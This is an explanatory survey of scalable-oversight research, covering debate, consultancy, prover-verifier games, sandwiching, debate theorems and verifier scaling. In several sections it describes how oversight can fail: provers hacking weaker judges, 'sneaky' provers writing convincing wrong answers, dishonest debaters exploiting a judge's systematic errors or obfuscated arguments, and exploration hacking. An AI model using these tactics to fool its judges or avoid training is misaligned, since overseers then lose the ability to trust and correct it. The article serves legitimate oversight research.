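# How AI oversight protocols scale with model size and with the capability gap between prover and verifier

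## Weaker judges, stronger models and what "scaling" can mean

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. The supervision can take the form of labels, reward signals or critiques. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ask that it stay reliable beyond the point where models reach roughly human-level performance. In most techniques, a weaker party, either a person or a smaller model, judges a stronger model's work, usually with some help. These techniques are called oversight protocols, and whether scaling makes them work better or worse depends a good deal on what is growing.

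Developers shape language models partly by rewarding the outputs that an evaluator rates highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the evaluator is a person; in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), it is another model. Both methods rely on an evaluator that can tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No person could reliably tell whether the program does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Some tasks, such as open-ended research and summarizing long documents, also have no automatic checker that could replace the judge. A copy of the model could do the judging, but a developer who does not yet trust the model has little reason to trust the copy. The remaining candidates are people and older or smaller models. *Debate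 Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural path for development in which each generation of models judges the next during training. Repeating that step creates a chain called nested oversight.

The *prover* is the model whose answer is being examined. Depending on the protocol, papers also call it the policy, generator, proposer, debater or consultant. The *verifier* is whoever decides whether to accept the answer, and a *judge* is a verifier that reads an answer or a transcript of arguments and gives a verdict. A *critic* is a model that assesses the prover's answer for the judge. The *capability gap* is the difference in skill between prover and verifier. A figure for this gap means little without the measure used, which may be parameters, benchmark scores, accuracy on the task, or Elo, a rating based on games won and lost.

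### One wrong sum under several protocols

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) includes a solution that a small model wrote during training. The task was to find how many pictures three people drew in total if Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly calculated 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

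In direct judging, the judge sees the problem and the solution, but no reference answer, and decides whether the final answer is correct. Wang's 7-billion-parameter judge, checking a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accepted the wrong answer 31 with a score of 0.82 out of 1. The solution is fluent and correct until the last sum, so little on the surface looks suspicious. In direct question answering, the judge solves the problem without seeing anyone else's work. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, use this as a baseline, since a protocol adds nothing if the judge is no more accurate with it than alone.

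Consultancy gives the judge one adviser. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced it as a baseline in which a coin flip decides which of two answers the consultant must defend. Half the time, then, the consultant argues for 31, and the judge can ask questions but hears from no opponent. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, where raters cannot tell true from false and training therefore rewards whatever sounds true. In open consultancy, named in Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), the model picks its own side, so a model that computed 41 never has to defend 31. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, regard the open version as the cleaner baseline, because forcing the consultant to defend false answers makes consultancy look artificially bad. A large win for debate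 over consultancy with assigned answers is therefore weaker evidence for debate than it may appear.

Debate adds an opponent. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a zero-sum game in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. If Alice answers 31 and Bob answers 41, Bob can point out that 5 + 8 = 13 and 13 + 28 = 41. The judge then has two small additions to check and no longer has to find the mistake unprompted. Objections can also be wrong. If Bob falsely claims that Quincy drew 20 more than Randy, Alice's best reply is to point to the wording of the problem. Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim and which is surely true for this sum.

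Experiments have assigned the debaters' roles in several ways. In open debate, one side chooses its answer and the other must oppose it. In proposer–critic debate, the prover gives a solution and a critic argues about it. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the solution, while Kenton and colleagues (2026) reward the critic only for the judge's votes against it.

The prover-verifier game uses the wrong sum as training material. In the version of Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, one model plays two roles. The "helpful" prover earns reward for solutions that are correct and convincing, the "sneaky" prover for solutions that are incorrect and convincing, and a fluent derivation ending in 31 is just what the sneaky prover is after. A smaller verifier trains on a mixture of both kinds, with the true answers available,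 and may learn to check last lines. The prover then trains against the improved verifier, and the rounds repeat. Write $v(x,z)$ for the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, on solution $z$ to problem $x$. The game aims at two properties:

- Completeness: for every problem the helpful prover's solution is correct and $v = 1$.
- Soundness: whenever any prover from the same model family produces an incorrect solution, $v = 0$.

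No neural network meets either condition exactly. Kirchner and colleagues settle for a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that recognises most of the prover's correct solutions and accepts few incorrect ones under a limited amount of attack. The verifier sees one solution at a time, with no opponent to point out the bad addition, so its ability to detect such errors has to come from training.

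### Sandwiching

Testing an oversight protocol requires someone who knows the right answer. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues turned into an experiment, places the model between non-experts and experts. The non-experts understand the task but cannot reliably do or supervise it without help. The model has most of the skill but does not apply it reliably. The experts can reliably do and supervise the task, but they take no part until the end.

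In the inner loop, the non-experts work on the model until they believe it performs well. The experts then compare the result with what they get when they supervise the model themselves. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight technique and start again. They hope to find a technique that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, because no experts could catch the failure if the model were superhuman.

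Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways. They let participants chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant, but not retrain it, and they used test labels in place of experts. The tasks were MMLU, a set of exam questions, and QuALITY, which asks questions about stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had a five-minute limit on QuALITY.

| Accuracy, % | MMLU | QuALITY (timed) |
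|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The pair beat either member alone by a good margin but still fell well short of the experts. The experiment was small, with five participants per task and 100 questions per condition. For each task, the analysis excluded one participant who scored too well unaided. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which no real overseer of a superhuman model would. Their confidence also exceeded their accuracy. When the group's weighted vote on MMLU reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

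The design is still in use. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert directs a strong model on software tasks, and experts evaluate how close the result came to what that user wanted. Many other studies replace the people. Kenton and colleagues (2024), for example, used weaker models instead of non-experts and fixed labels instead of experts, which is cheaper and much faster.

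### Ways of making a gap

The most common way to create a capability gap is to use a smaller model as the judge. This suits studies of scale because experimenters can vary the gap in steps, as Kirchner and colleagues do with pretraining compute. But size only loosely predicts skill, and "a weaker model judging a stronger one" can describe a small gap or a large one. One of Wang's judges has 0.39 times the prover's parameters and solves 58.5% of the test problems, compared with the prover's 61%. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, one judge solves 65.2% of coding problems and its prover solves 73.7%, while another judge solves 12.5% of logic puzzles and its prover solves 62.5%.

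In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, debaters had read a story of about 27,700 characters on average, while the judge saw only their arguments and short certified quotations, which could expose at most 1.8% of an average story per round. Debaters and judges came from the same pool of 19 people, so the judges were no worse at reasoning. Giving them the story would have closed the gap at once. The 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues support this, since every judge model, even the weakest, did best when it read the article.

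A third method limits how much the judge can reason in writing, while leaving its knowledge intact. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues turned off their judge's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) and limited its visible reply to fewer than fifty words.

Weaker judges can also be people who do not know the subject. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from non-experts on little-known scientific and technological developments. People bring prior beliefs to a debate. They also have limited patience, so the debaters in that study had to keep each turn under 100 words.

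A result for one kind of gap doesn't automatically apply to another. When the judge lacks a text, a debater can help by quoting the right paragraph, and certification ensures that the quotation is accurate. In the picture problem, the judge has all the evidence but fails to add it up, and no certification checks the debater's arithmetic, so it can be false. Kenton and colleagues note a further limit of using model judges in their 2026 experiment, which is that the judge and prover share similar architectures and training data, while a person judging a superhuman system may fail in quite different ways.

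### What the studies measure

*Judge accuracy* is the share of the judge's verdicts that are right. *Prover accuracy* is the share of the prover's answers that are right. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. If $p$ is prover accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the false positive rate, then for a judge who accepts or rejects one answer at a time

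$$\text{judge accuracy} = p\,t + (1-p)(1-f).$$

Judge accuracy can change with the prover even if the judge stays the same. In an invented example, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. If the prover is right 60% of the time, judge accuracy is 74%. If the prover is right 90% of the time, judge accuracy rises to 86%, though the judge is no better at catching errors. A third prover is right 80% of the time, but its mistakes are subtle and the judge accepts 95% of them. Judge accuracy is then 73%, slightly lower than with the first prover, even though prover accuracy is 20 points higher.

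The judge's approval and correctness can also diverge because the prover learns to exploit the judge's errors, which is called judge hacking. In one of Wang's runs, the judge's acceptance rate on test answers rose from 57% to 91% over 150 training steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. Elasky and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm in training than false negatives because they reward flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. They report macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong answers, because plain accuracy overrates a judge that always gives the same verdict.

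*Performance gap recovered* says how much of the distance from a weak baseline to a ceiling a method covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{weak baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak baseline}}.$$

Burns and colleagues fine-tune a strong model on a weak model's labels. Their baseline is the weak supervisor's own score, and their ceiling is the score of the strong model trained on true labels. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 paper uses a different baseline, the prover trained against the judge without debate. That prover peaks at 72.6% accuracy, the one trained by debate at 74.7%, and the one trained on true answers at 77.3%. Debate thus recovers 45% of the gap between baseline and ceiling, but that is only about two percentage points.

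### Four things that can grow

An experimenter can use a larger judge with the same prover, or the reverse. Kenton and colleagues did both in 2024, first testing four judge models on the same debaters and then varying the debaters under a fixed judge. An experimenter can also enlarge the judge and prover together while keeping the capability gap between them roughly constant, as Wang does by pairing judges and provers of different sizes at similar gaps. Finally, an experimenter can increase optimisation pressure without changing model size, by training for more steps against the judge or by picking the most persuasive of many samples.

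Human judges do not improve much from year to year, so a developer who relies on them faces the case where only the prover grows. A developer who uses each generation of models to judge the next is closer to the case where the gap stays constant, provided that progress is steady. The table below gives invented judge accuracies for an imaginary protocol.

| Judge accuracy, % (invented) | Small judge | Medium judge | Large judge |
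|---|---|---|---|
| Medium prover | 70 | 80 | 88 |
| Large prover | 62 | 74 | 84 |
| Very large prover | 55 | 68 | 79 |

Accuracy rises across each row, as the judge gets larger, and falls down each column, as the prover gets larger. The small judge drops from 70% to 55%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Along the diagonal, where the judge is always one size below the prover, accuracy rises from 70% to 74% to 79% because each larger judge raises accuracy more than each larger prover lowers it. If each larger prover lowered accuracy by 12 points, accuracy would fall along the diagonal too. Two research groups could therefore test this same protocol and correctly report opposite trends.

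The table doesn't show the effect of training. The medium judge's accuracy might start at 74% against the large prover and fall to 60% after a few hundred training steps, with both models staying the same size. In practice, the effects of pressure and prover skill are hard to separate. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the prover began slightly below its judge's own solving accuracy of about 66% and overtook it early in training, so a longer run meant a wider gap as well as more pressure. In Wang's runs, no prover's average accuracy on held-out problems rose by more than 4 points, so the effect of pressure was more or less isolated.

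## What the theorems promise when the prover is far stronger

Most of the theory of debate comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they take to solve. Here the capability gap is a difference in computing power. The verifier is a fast program, while the debaters may compute for much longer, sometimes without any limit. Irving and colleagues proved the first such result in 2018, showing that a judge that runs in polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly.

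Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the question's length $n$, such as $n^2$, rather than exponentially, like $2^n$. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it takes exponential time. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

The proof adds turns one at a time. Let $H$ be the judge's program. A judge working alone computes $H(q)$ for a question $q$, which covers the class P. If one prover may supply a piece of evidence $x$, the judge can settle whether any $x$ exists that makes $H(q,x)$ accept, which covers the larger class NP. If an opponent may then answer with $y$, the prover wins only when some $x$ survives every possible $y$. Polynomially many turns give

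$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots),$$

and every problem in PSPACE has this form. Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only", since they do not expect trained models to reach all of PSPACE. Their point is that the judge's supervision need not be what limits the models.

### Halving a disagreement

Counting primes shows how a slow judge can keep up. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. The rules require her to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Since her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on.

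| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 |
| 61–64 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 |
| 63–64 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 |
| 63 | 1 | 0 | – |

The judge checks six small additions and then whether 63 is prime. Alice loses because 63 = 7 × 9. If she had given the correct answer, 18, Bob could not have pointed to a false half.

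Doubling the range adds only one round. For numbers of 200 binary digits, the debate takes about 200 rounds, while the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes on the order of $2^{100}$ steps. The debate works even when the debaters are far more capable than the judge, because the judge only checks additions and one number. But Alice has to know the true count to answer honestly, and Bob has to know which half's count is false to catch a lie. The theorem ensures this by assuming that both have unlimited computing power.

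### Flaws that neither side can find

This scheme can break down when debaters have limits, as real ones do, even if they are equally capable. Beth Barnes described this failure, the obfuscated arguments problem, in 2020 after it had come up unprompted in experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with large numbers that are hard to factor.

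Let $x$ be the product of two large random primes. A standard test, Miller–Rabin, quickly shows that $x$ is not prime, but no known efficient method for ordinary computers finds its factors. Alice nevertheless claims that $x$ is prime. To support this, she divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of $x$ into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Alice and Bob both know that one of these ten claims is false, but neither can tell which. Bob has to guess, Alice divides the interval he picked into ten more, and he guesses again. With five rounds of ten subclaims each and only one path to the flaw, Bob finds it on average once in 100,000 debates.

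The judge sees an argument that survives nearly every challenge, and an honest argument about a real prime looks the same. A judge who accepts whatever nobody refutes will accept Alice's lie, while one who rejects such arguments will also reject true ones. Debate was supposed to work because lying is harder than refuting a lie, but here lying takes little computing, and refuting the lie in the required way would take more than either debater has.

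### Writing out every step

One way around the problem is to drop the halving and require a full written argument, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* does (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs far less. The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power.

In a task that a patient person could check in $T$ steps, some of which call for human judgement, Alice writes out all the steps. Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find any real mistake by redoing the steps in order, which takes work proportional to about $T\log T$. If there is no mistake, even an opponent with unlimited power has no wrong step to point to. The number of human judgements stays constant as $T$ grows. If a model drafted a legal contract,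 the raters would read a fixed number of sentences however long the contract was.

People do not always agree with each other or with themselves, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version for noisy judgements. One of their examples is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice excludes a study and predicts that a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters check the study for a clear flaw, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to 3/4.

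This version needs an extra condition, because tiny errors in thousands of such probabilities could add up to a wrong conclusion. The condition is that if every probability shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most $K$ times that amount. The number of human judgements then grows with $K^2$ and still does not depend on $T$. Even with $K = 1$, though, the protocol as printed calls for roughly 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step. Constants in such proofs are seldom tight, and the version that the team checked in the proof language Lean uses different ones, but the theorem is still not a practical guide to how many human judgements to plan for.

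The dishonest side's extra power therefore does not affect the guarantee, which makes it much stronger than the 2018 theorem's. The capability gap still matters because the theorem requires a written argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an extremely powerful system might carry out efficient computations for which there is no reasonably short argument that a person could check. The theorem does not cover those computations. It also assumes that the debaters know accurately how a person would judge any step, which may overestimate them.

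### Estimating where the flaw might be

A complete argument is expensive. A model that wrote a large program would have to document every piece of it so thoroughly that the documentation already answered any objection. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, goes back to splitting claims but changes Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how probable he thinks it is that the answer is yes.
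2. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for all of them together, including how they depend on each other.
3. Alice picks the subclaim where she thinks Bob is most mistaken and says whether his figure is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice earns a reward, and Bob loses the same amount, when the final human verdict or Bob's new figures contradict his earlier figure in the direction she predicted.

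Suppose Alice again claims that the hard-to-factor $x$ is prime, and Bob gives this a probability of zero. He says that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor and that each is equally likely. Each of Alice's subclaims then has a 90% chance of being true, but they cannot all be true, so Bob's estimates are consistent. Alice does not know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a true subclaim, on which Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. After another split of the same kind, he is off by about one point. Alice's reward shrinks towards zero, and Bob wins without factoring $x$.

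Unfortunately, a dishonest Bob can use the same trick on a true argument. If $x$ really is prime, he can still say that one interval contains a factor, and he is again off by only 10 points on each. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need the argument to be *stable*. Let $z$ be the true answers to the subclaims and $M(z)$ the conclusion that follows from them. An argument is $\rho$-stable at that point if, for any $\epsilon$ and any random set of answers $z'$ that gets each subclaim wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$,

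$$\Pr[M(z') \neq M(z)] \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

A small $\rho$ means that slight doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose a proof has 300 steps that must all hold. If exactly one step is wrong and nobody knows which, a doubt of 1/300 about each step is enough to overturn the proof, so $\rho = 300$. Now suppose the claim is that most of 300 drug trials favour a drug, and 200 of them do. Bob would need a doubt of 1/4 about each of the 200 favourable trials to overturn this claim, so $\rho = 4$. Evidence that accumulates from many sources tends to be stable, while mathematical proofs tend not to be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might leave mathematical subclaims to a proof checker.

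The theorem gives a lower and an upper bound on Alice's expected reward. If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and makes a stable argument, her expected reward is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against a Bob of any size, where $d$ is the depth of the debate. For any Alice, honest or not, some Bob can limit her average reward to about $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the share of questions she answers correctly. Only the lower bound requires stability, so an honest Alice can lose the debate if her argument is unstable, but instability does not let a dishonest Alice exceed the upper bound.

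The current theorem dates from a July 2026 revision. The original version had an error in its definition of stability, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed. The correct definition limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability, while the mistaken one used probabilities conditional on other subclaims.

The human judge can be far weaker than Alice, the prover, provided the judge can evaluate the last, smallest claims. But Bob, the estimator, needs more computing power than Alice. The bound on his size contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. Bob also needs to be able to query Alice's own strategy. The theorem therefore doesn't cover replacing Bob with a smaller trusted model.

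The proof also does not provide a way to build Bob. It shows that he exists by adjusting his probabilities step by step until Alice cannot tell them from the truth, and each adjustment uses the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that this algorithm "cannot be run", so training would have to find such a Bob by other means. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions, so the judge can still get individual ones wrong.

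### Few checks, and what happens when one is wrong

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits of a debate that the verifier must inspect to decide correctly. It proves that the problems for which this number grows at most logarithmically with input length are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a limited amount of advance help for each input length.

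Their construction resembles the written argument above. Suppose a circuit of $s$ simple logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one he claims is wrong. The verifier reads the name, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits, and then the gate's output and two inputs, for a total of $\log_2 s + 3$ one-bit queries. A million gates take 23 queries. For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 queries regardless of the problem's difficulty. That is the minimum for any problem that depends on the whole input. By the formula above, a procedure with $10^{18}$ gates could take about 63.

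The debaters can again be arbitrarily strong. But each query is one bit, and the measure excludes the time a person takes to decide that bit. The proofs also assume that the verifier makes no mistakes and that the debaters know how it works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters and opaque verifiers, such as language models, as open problems.

The assumption about mistakes matters a great deal because the verdict rests on a single check. A judge might correctly recognise every prime up to 100 but also mistake 91 (7 × 13) for a prime. There are 25 primes up to 100, but Alice can claim 26 by counting 91. Bob correctly disputes the half with the false count each time, the debate narrows to 91, and the judge sides with Alice. If Alice honestly claims 25, Bob can dispute the half that contains 91 each time and win. The judge is right about 99% of single numbers but gets the count wrong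 every time, as long as the dishonest debater knows about this error. If the judge instead made errors at random on 1% of checks, the count would be right 99% of the time.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata's *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) addresses this kind of failure. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and diverse juries might reduce the risk. Irving and colleagues suggested majority votes in 2018. They expected debate to work if judges were above some threshold of quality, but were unsure whether people meet it. The example of 91 suggests that average accuracy would be a poor way to define that threshold.

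Juries help to the extent that their members make different mistakes. If each of three judges is wrong about a random 1% of claims, independently of the others, a majority is wrong about roughly 0.03%. That is a large improvement, but among a million possible claims it leaves about 300 that would fool the jury. As the capability gap grows, the prover can search for rarer errors, and a strong enough prover might find one of these. This is why Voudouris and colleagues stress the worst case over all the claims a debater could steer towards.

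Adding more judges helps little if they share a bias. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people sided with the biased debater in 121 of 196 judgments, so a majority vote could easily have made the results worse. Model judges also make overlapping errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge panel beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

The 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can tolerate a judge who is wrong on some subset of questions. As a partial remedy, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes strengthening the procedure that the debate stands in for, including when it consults people and how it trains them. Wei Dai asked in reply how to choose $\epsilon$, the rate of human error that such a scheme should tolerate. It is hard to see how to measure that rate on questions where nobody knows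 the right answers.

### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Both roles started from the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and later runs used models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Commercial models replaced the human who judges the end of each debate, and a majority vote over several checks decided the verdict. The estimator was trained after every round of debates to bring its probabilities closer to these verdicts, while the prover was trained by reinforcement learning after every fifth round. This schedule follows the theory, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds a near-best reply.

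The small estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, or close to zero in the larger models. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the estimator's guesses were all near 50%, and the prover's subclaims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support.

The statistical distance between the trained prover and its starting point stayed almost flat, so the prover had hardly changed. Guan and Hou write that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. The prover therefore had not learned to exploit its estimator, although the abstract describes agents that converge to "degenerate strategies that exploit estimator weaknesses" or to uninformative equilibria.

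The failure is therefore weak evidence against the theorem, which applies only if the prover can answer its own subclaims, its arguments are stable and the estimator has computing power to spare. None of these conditions held. The estimator was the same size as the prover, and neither model could reliably break a question down. The debates were also shallow, and Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol was meant to solve. They agree that their results do not refute the framework. They also argue that the failure was structural and not a matter of scale, but this is harder to accept because the runs lasted only around 100 iterations and used such small models.

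Still, the experiment exposes a gap between the theorem and practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, Alice answers almost all questions correctly at equilibrium, meaning once she has settled on a strategy that earns about as much as any other against Bob's near-best replies, but they do not prove that training reaches that equilibrium. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a complete case for safety would need. UK AISI's summary of the paper lists exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input as requirements alongside debate itself. On exploration, a talk on the same approach, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, adds that developers need to know that training converges, and so need to block exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying out the behaviour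 that training would reinforce. Guan and Hou's provers failed because they were too weak to learn the game, whereas a far stronger prover could fail to reach the honest equilibrium because it is capable enough to hack exploration.

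## Whether checking answers improves as fast as producing them

In the simplest oversight protocol, a judge or critic examines a finished answer and nobody argues the other side. As models grow, critics get better at finding mistakes, but the answers also contain fewer mistakes, and those that remain may be harder to find. Scale therefore makes a lone critic's job easier only if critics improve faster than the mistakes become harder to find.

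Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured both trends in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They fine-tuned five language models of different strengths to summarise some aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. Each model learned both tasks together, so the knowledge it uses to summarise should also be available when it criticises. In one example, the passage is about a quiet king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The model's summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom, and a helpful critique is that the summary should mention the game.

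Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. Human labellers found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models'. But when each model criticised its own summaries, labellers found the larger models' critiques helpful more often, even for summaries in which the labellers had found a flaw themselves. In this experiment, the models' critiques improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticise.

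The trend was less consistent on four artificial tasks with automatic checks, such as adding six-digit numbers and alphabetizing words. Saunders and colleagues write that they have no strong reason to think the trend is fundamental, and they did not know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning.

Critiques helped people too. Some labellers wrote summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Others found the flaw 27% of the time on their own, and still only 45% of the time with eight critiques from the best model. The share of their criticisms that were valid barely changed, so the improvement did not come from accepting whatever the model wrote.

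### Knowing about a flaw and explaining it

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to say why. Saunders and colleagues therefore compare three abilities on a common scale: generating answers ($G$), discriminating between flawed and sound answers ($D$), and writing critiques that reveal the flaws to a person ($C$). They define three gaps:

$$GD = D-G, \qquad GC = C-G, \qquad CD = D-C.$$

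A positive $GD$ gap means the model can identify which of its own answers are poor, so it could do better by discarding them. A positive $GC$ gap means people could use the model's critiques to improve or check its answers. A positive $CD$ gap means the model detects flaws it fails to explain.

By these definitions, $GD = GC + CD$. In a hypothetical example, a model's answers score 60 on average. The score rises to 64 if people choose among the answers with the help of the model's critiques, and to 70 if the model's discriminator chooses. The model's ability to tell good answers from bad therefore adds 10 points ($GD$), but people gain only 4 of them by using its critiques ($GC$), which leaves a gap of 6 ($CD$).

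The $CD$ gap matters most for oversight because a human judge can use only what the critic puts into words. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap closes as models grow. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they apparently still left out relevant knowledge.

### Two meanings of one gap

Later papers use the term "generation-verification gap" in different senses. Often it means how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one, so a large gap is good for oversight. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses it differently. A model produces many answers to each problem, a verifier picks one, and the gap is how far the results fall short of what a perfect verifier would achieve. The paper's method, Weaver, which combines several weak verifiers, kept narrowing this gap as the number of answers grew, while other selection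 methods stopped improving after a few answers.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tests whether checking is easier than solving in difficult, open-ended mathematics. Three models checked their own solutions step by step, and human annotators marked the same steps. On all but a few problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. The paper concludes that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the models they check.

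That comparison favors the verifier, though. If 80% of a solution's steps are correct, a verifier that accepts every step without reading it also judges 80% of them correctly. The result therefore shows only that the models did better than they would have by accepting every step.

For facts, the advantage of checking depends on what the model has learned. In experiments with made-up facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds a robust gap between checking and producing answers, but only within a certain range of exposure to the data. An earlier study found no gap on a set of factual questions. That result is plausible because someone who has never learned the date of a battle cannot work out whether a proposed date is right, whereas a verifier can follow the steps of a proof.

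### Which mistakes get past the verifier

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the verifier, the generator (the model that writes the answers) and the difficulty of the problem. They used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, and each model checked answers from all 15. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. The verifier saw one answer at a time, without a reference solution, and reasoned in writing before accepting or rejecting it.

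Verifiers rejected correct answers more often on harder problems, but their ability to catch wrong answers did not vary consistently with difficulty. A verifier tends to solve the problem itself and compare results, so it may reject a correct answer if its own solution is wrong. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the verifier had solved the problem incorrectly.

Verifiers caught fewer wrong answers when the generator was stronger. In mathematics, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, so the difference was not just due to the strong model failing on harder problems. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes, whereas a strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently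 to a wrong answer.

The effect on the error rate of accepted answers is large. Suppose a weak model is right half the time and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers. If the verifier also accepts 32% of the wrong ones, as it did with Llama, the error rate falls from 50% of all answers to 26% of accepted ones. Suppose a strong model is right 80% of the time and the verifier accepts 95% of its correct answers. If the verifier also accepts 83% of the wrong ones, as it did with Qwen3-32B, the error rate falls only from 20% to 18%. The strong model's accepted answers are still more reliable, but almost entirely because the model makes fewer errors before verification.

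Better problem-solvers were generally better verifiers, but how much better depended on problem difficulty, which Zhou and colleagues define by the average success rate of all 15 models. Verification improved steadily with the verifier's own problem-solving skill on problems that the models solved 40–50% of the time, but hardly improved on problems that they solved only 10–30% of the time. On these harder problems in mathematics, it levelled off at a balanced accuracy of about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected.

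That plateau is probably not permanent. "Hard" here means hard for models released in 2024 and early 2025, and many of these problems would be easy for a current model. But scalable oversight is mostly concerned with problems that are hard for whatever verifier is in use, and a somewhat better verifier helped least on hard problems.

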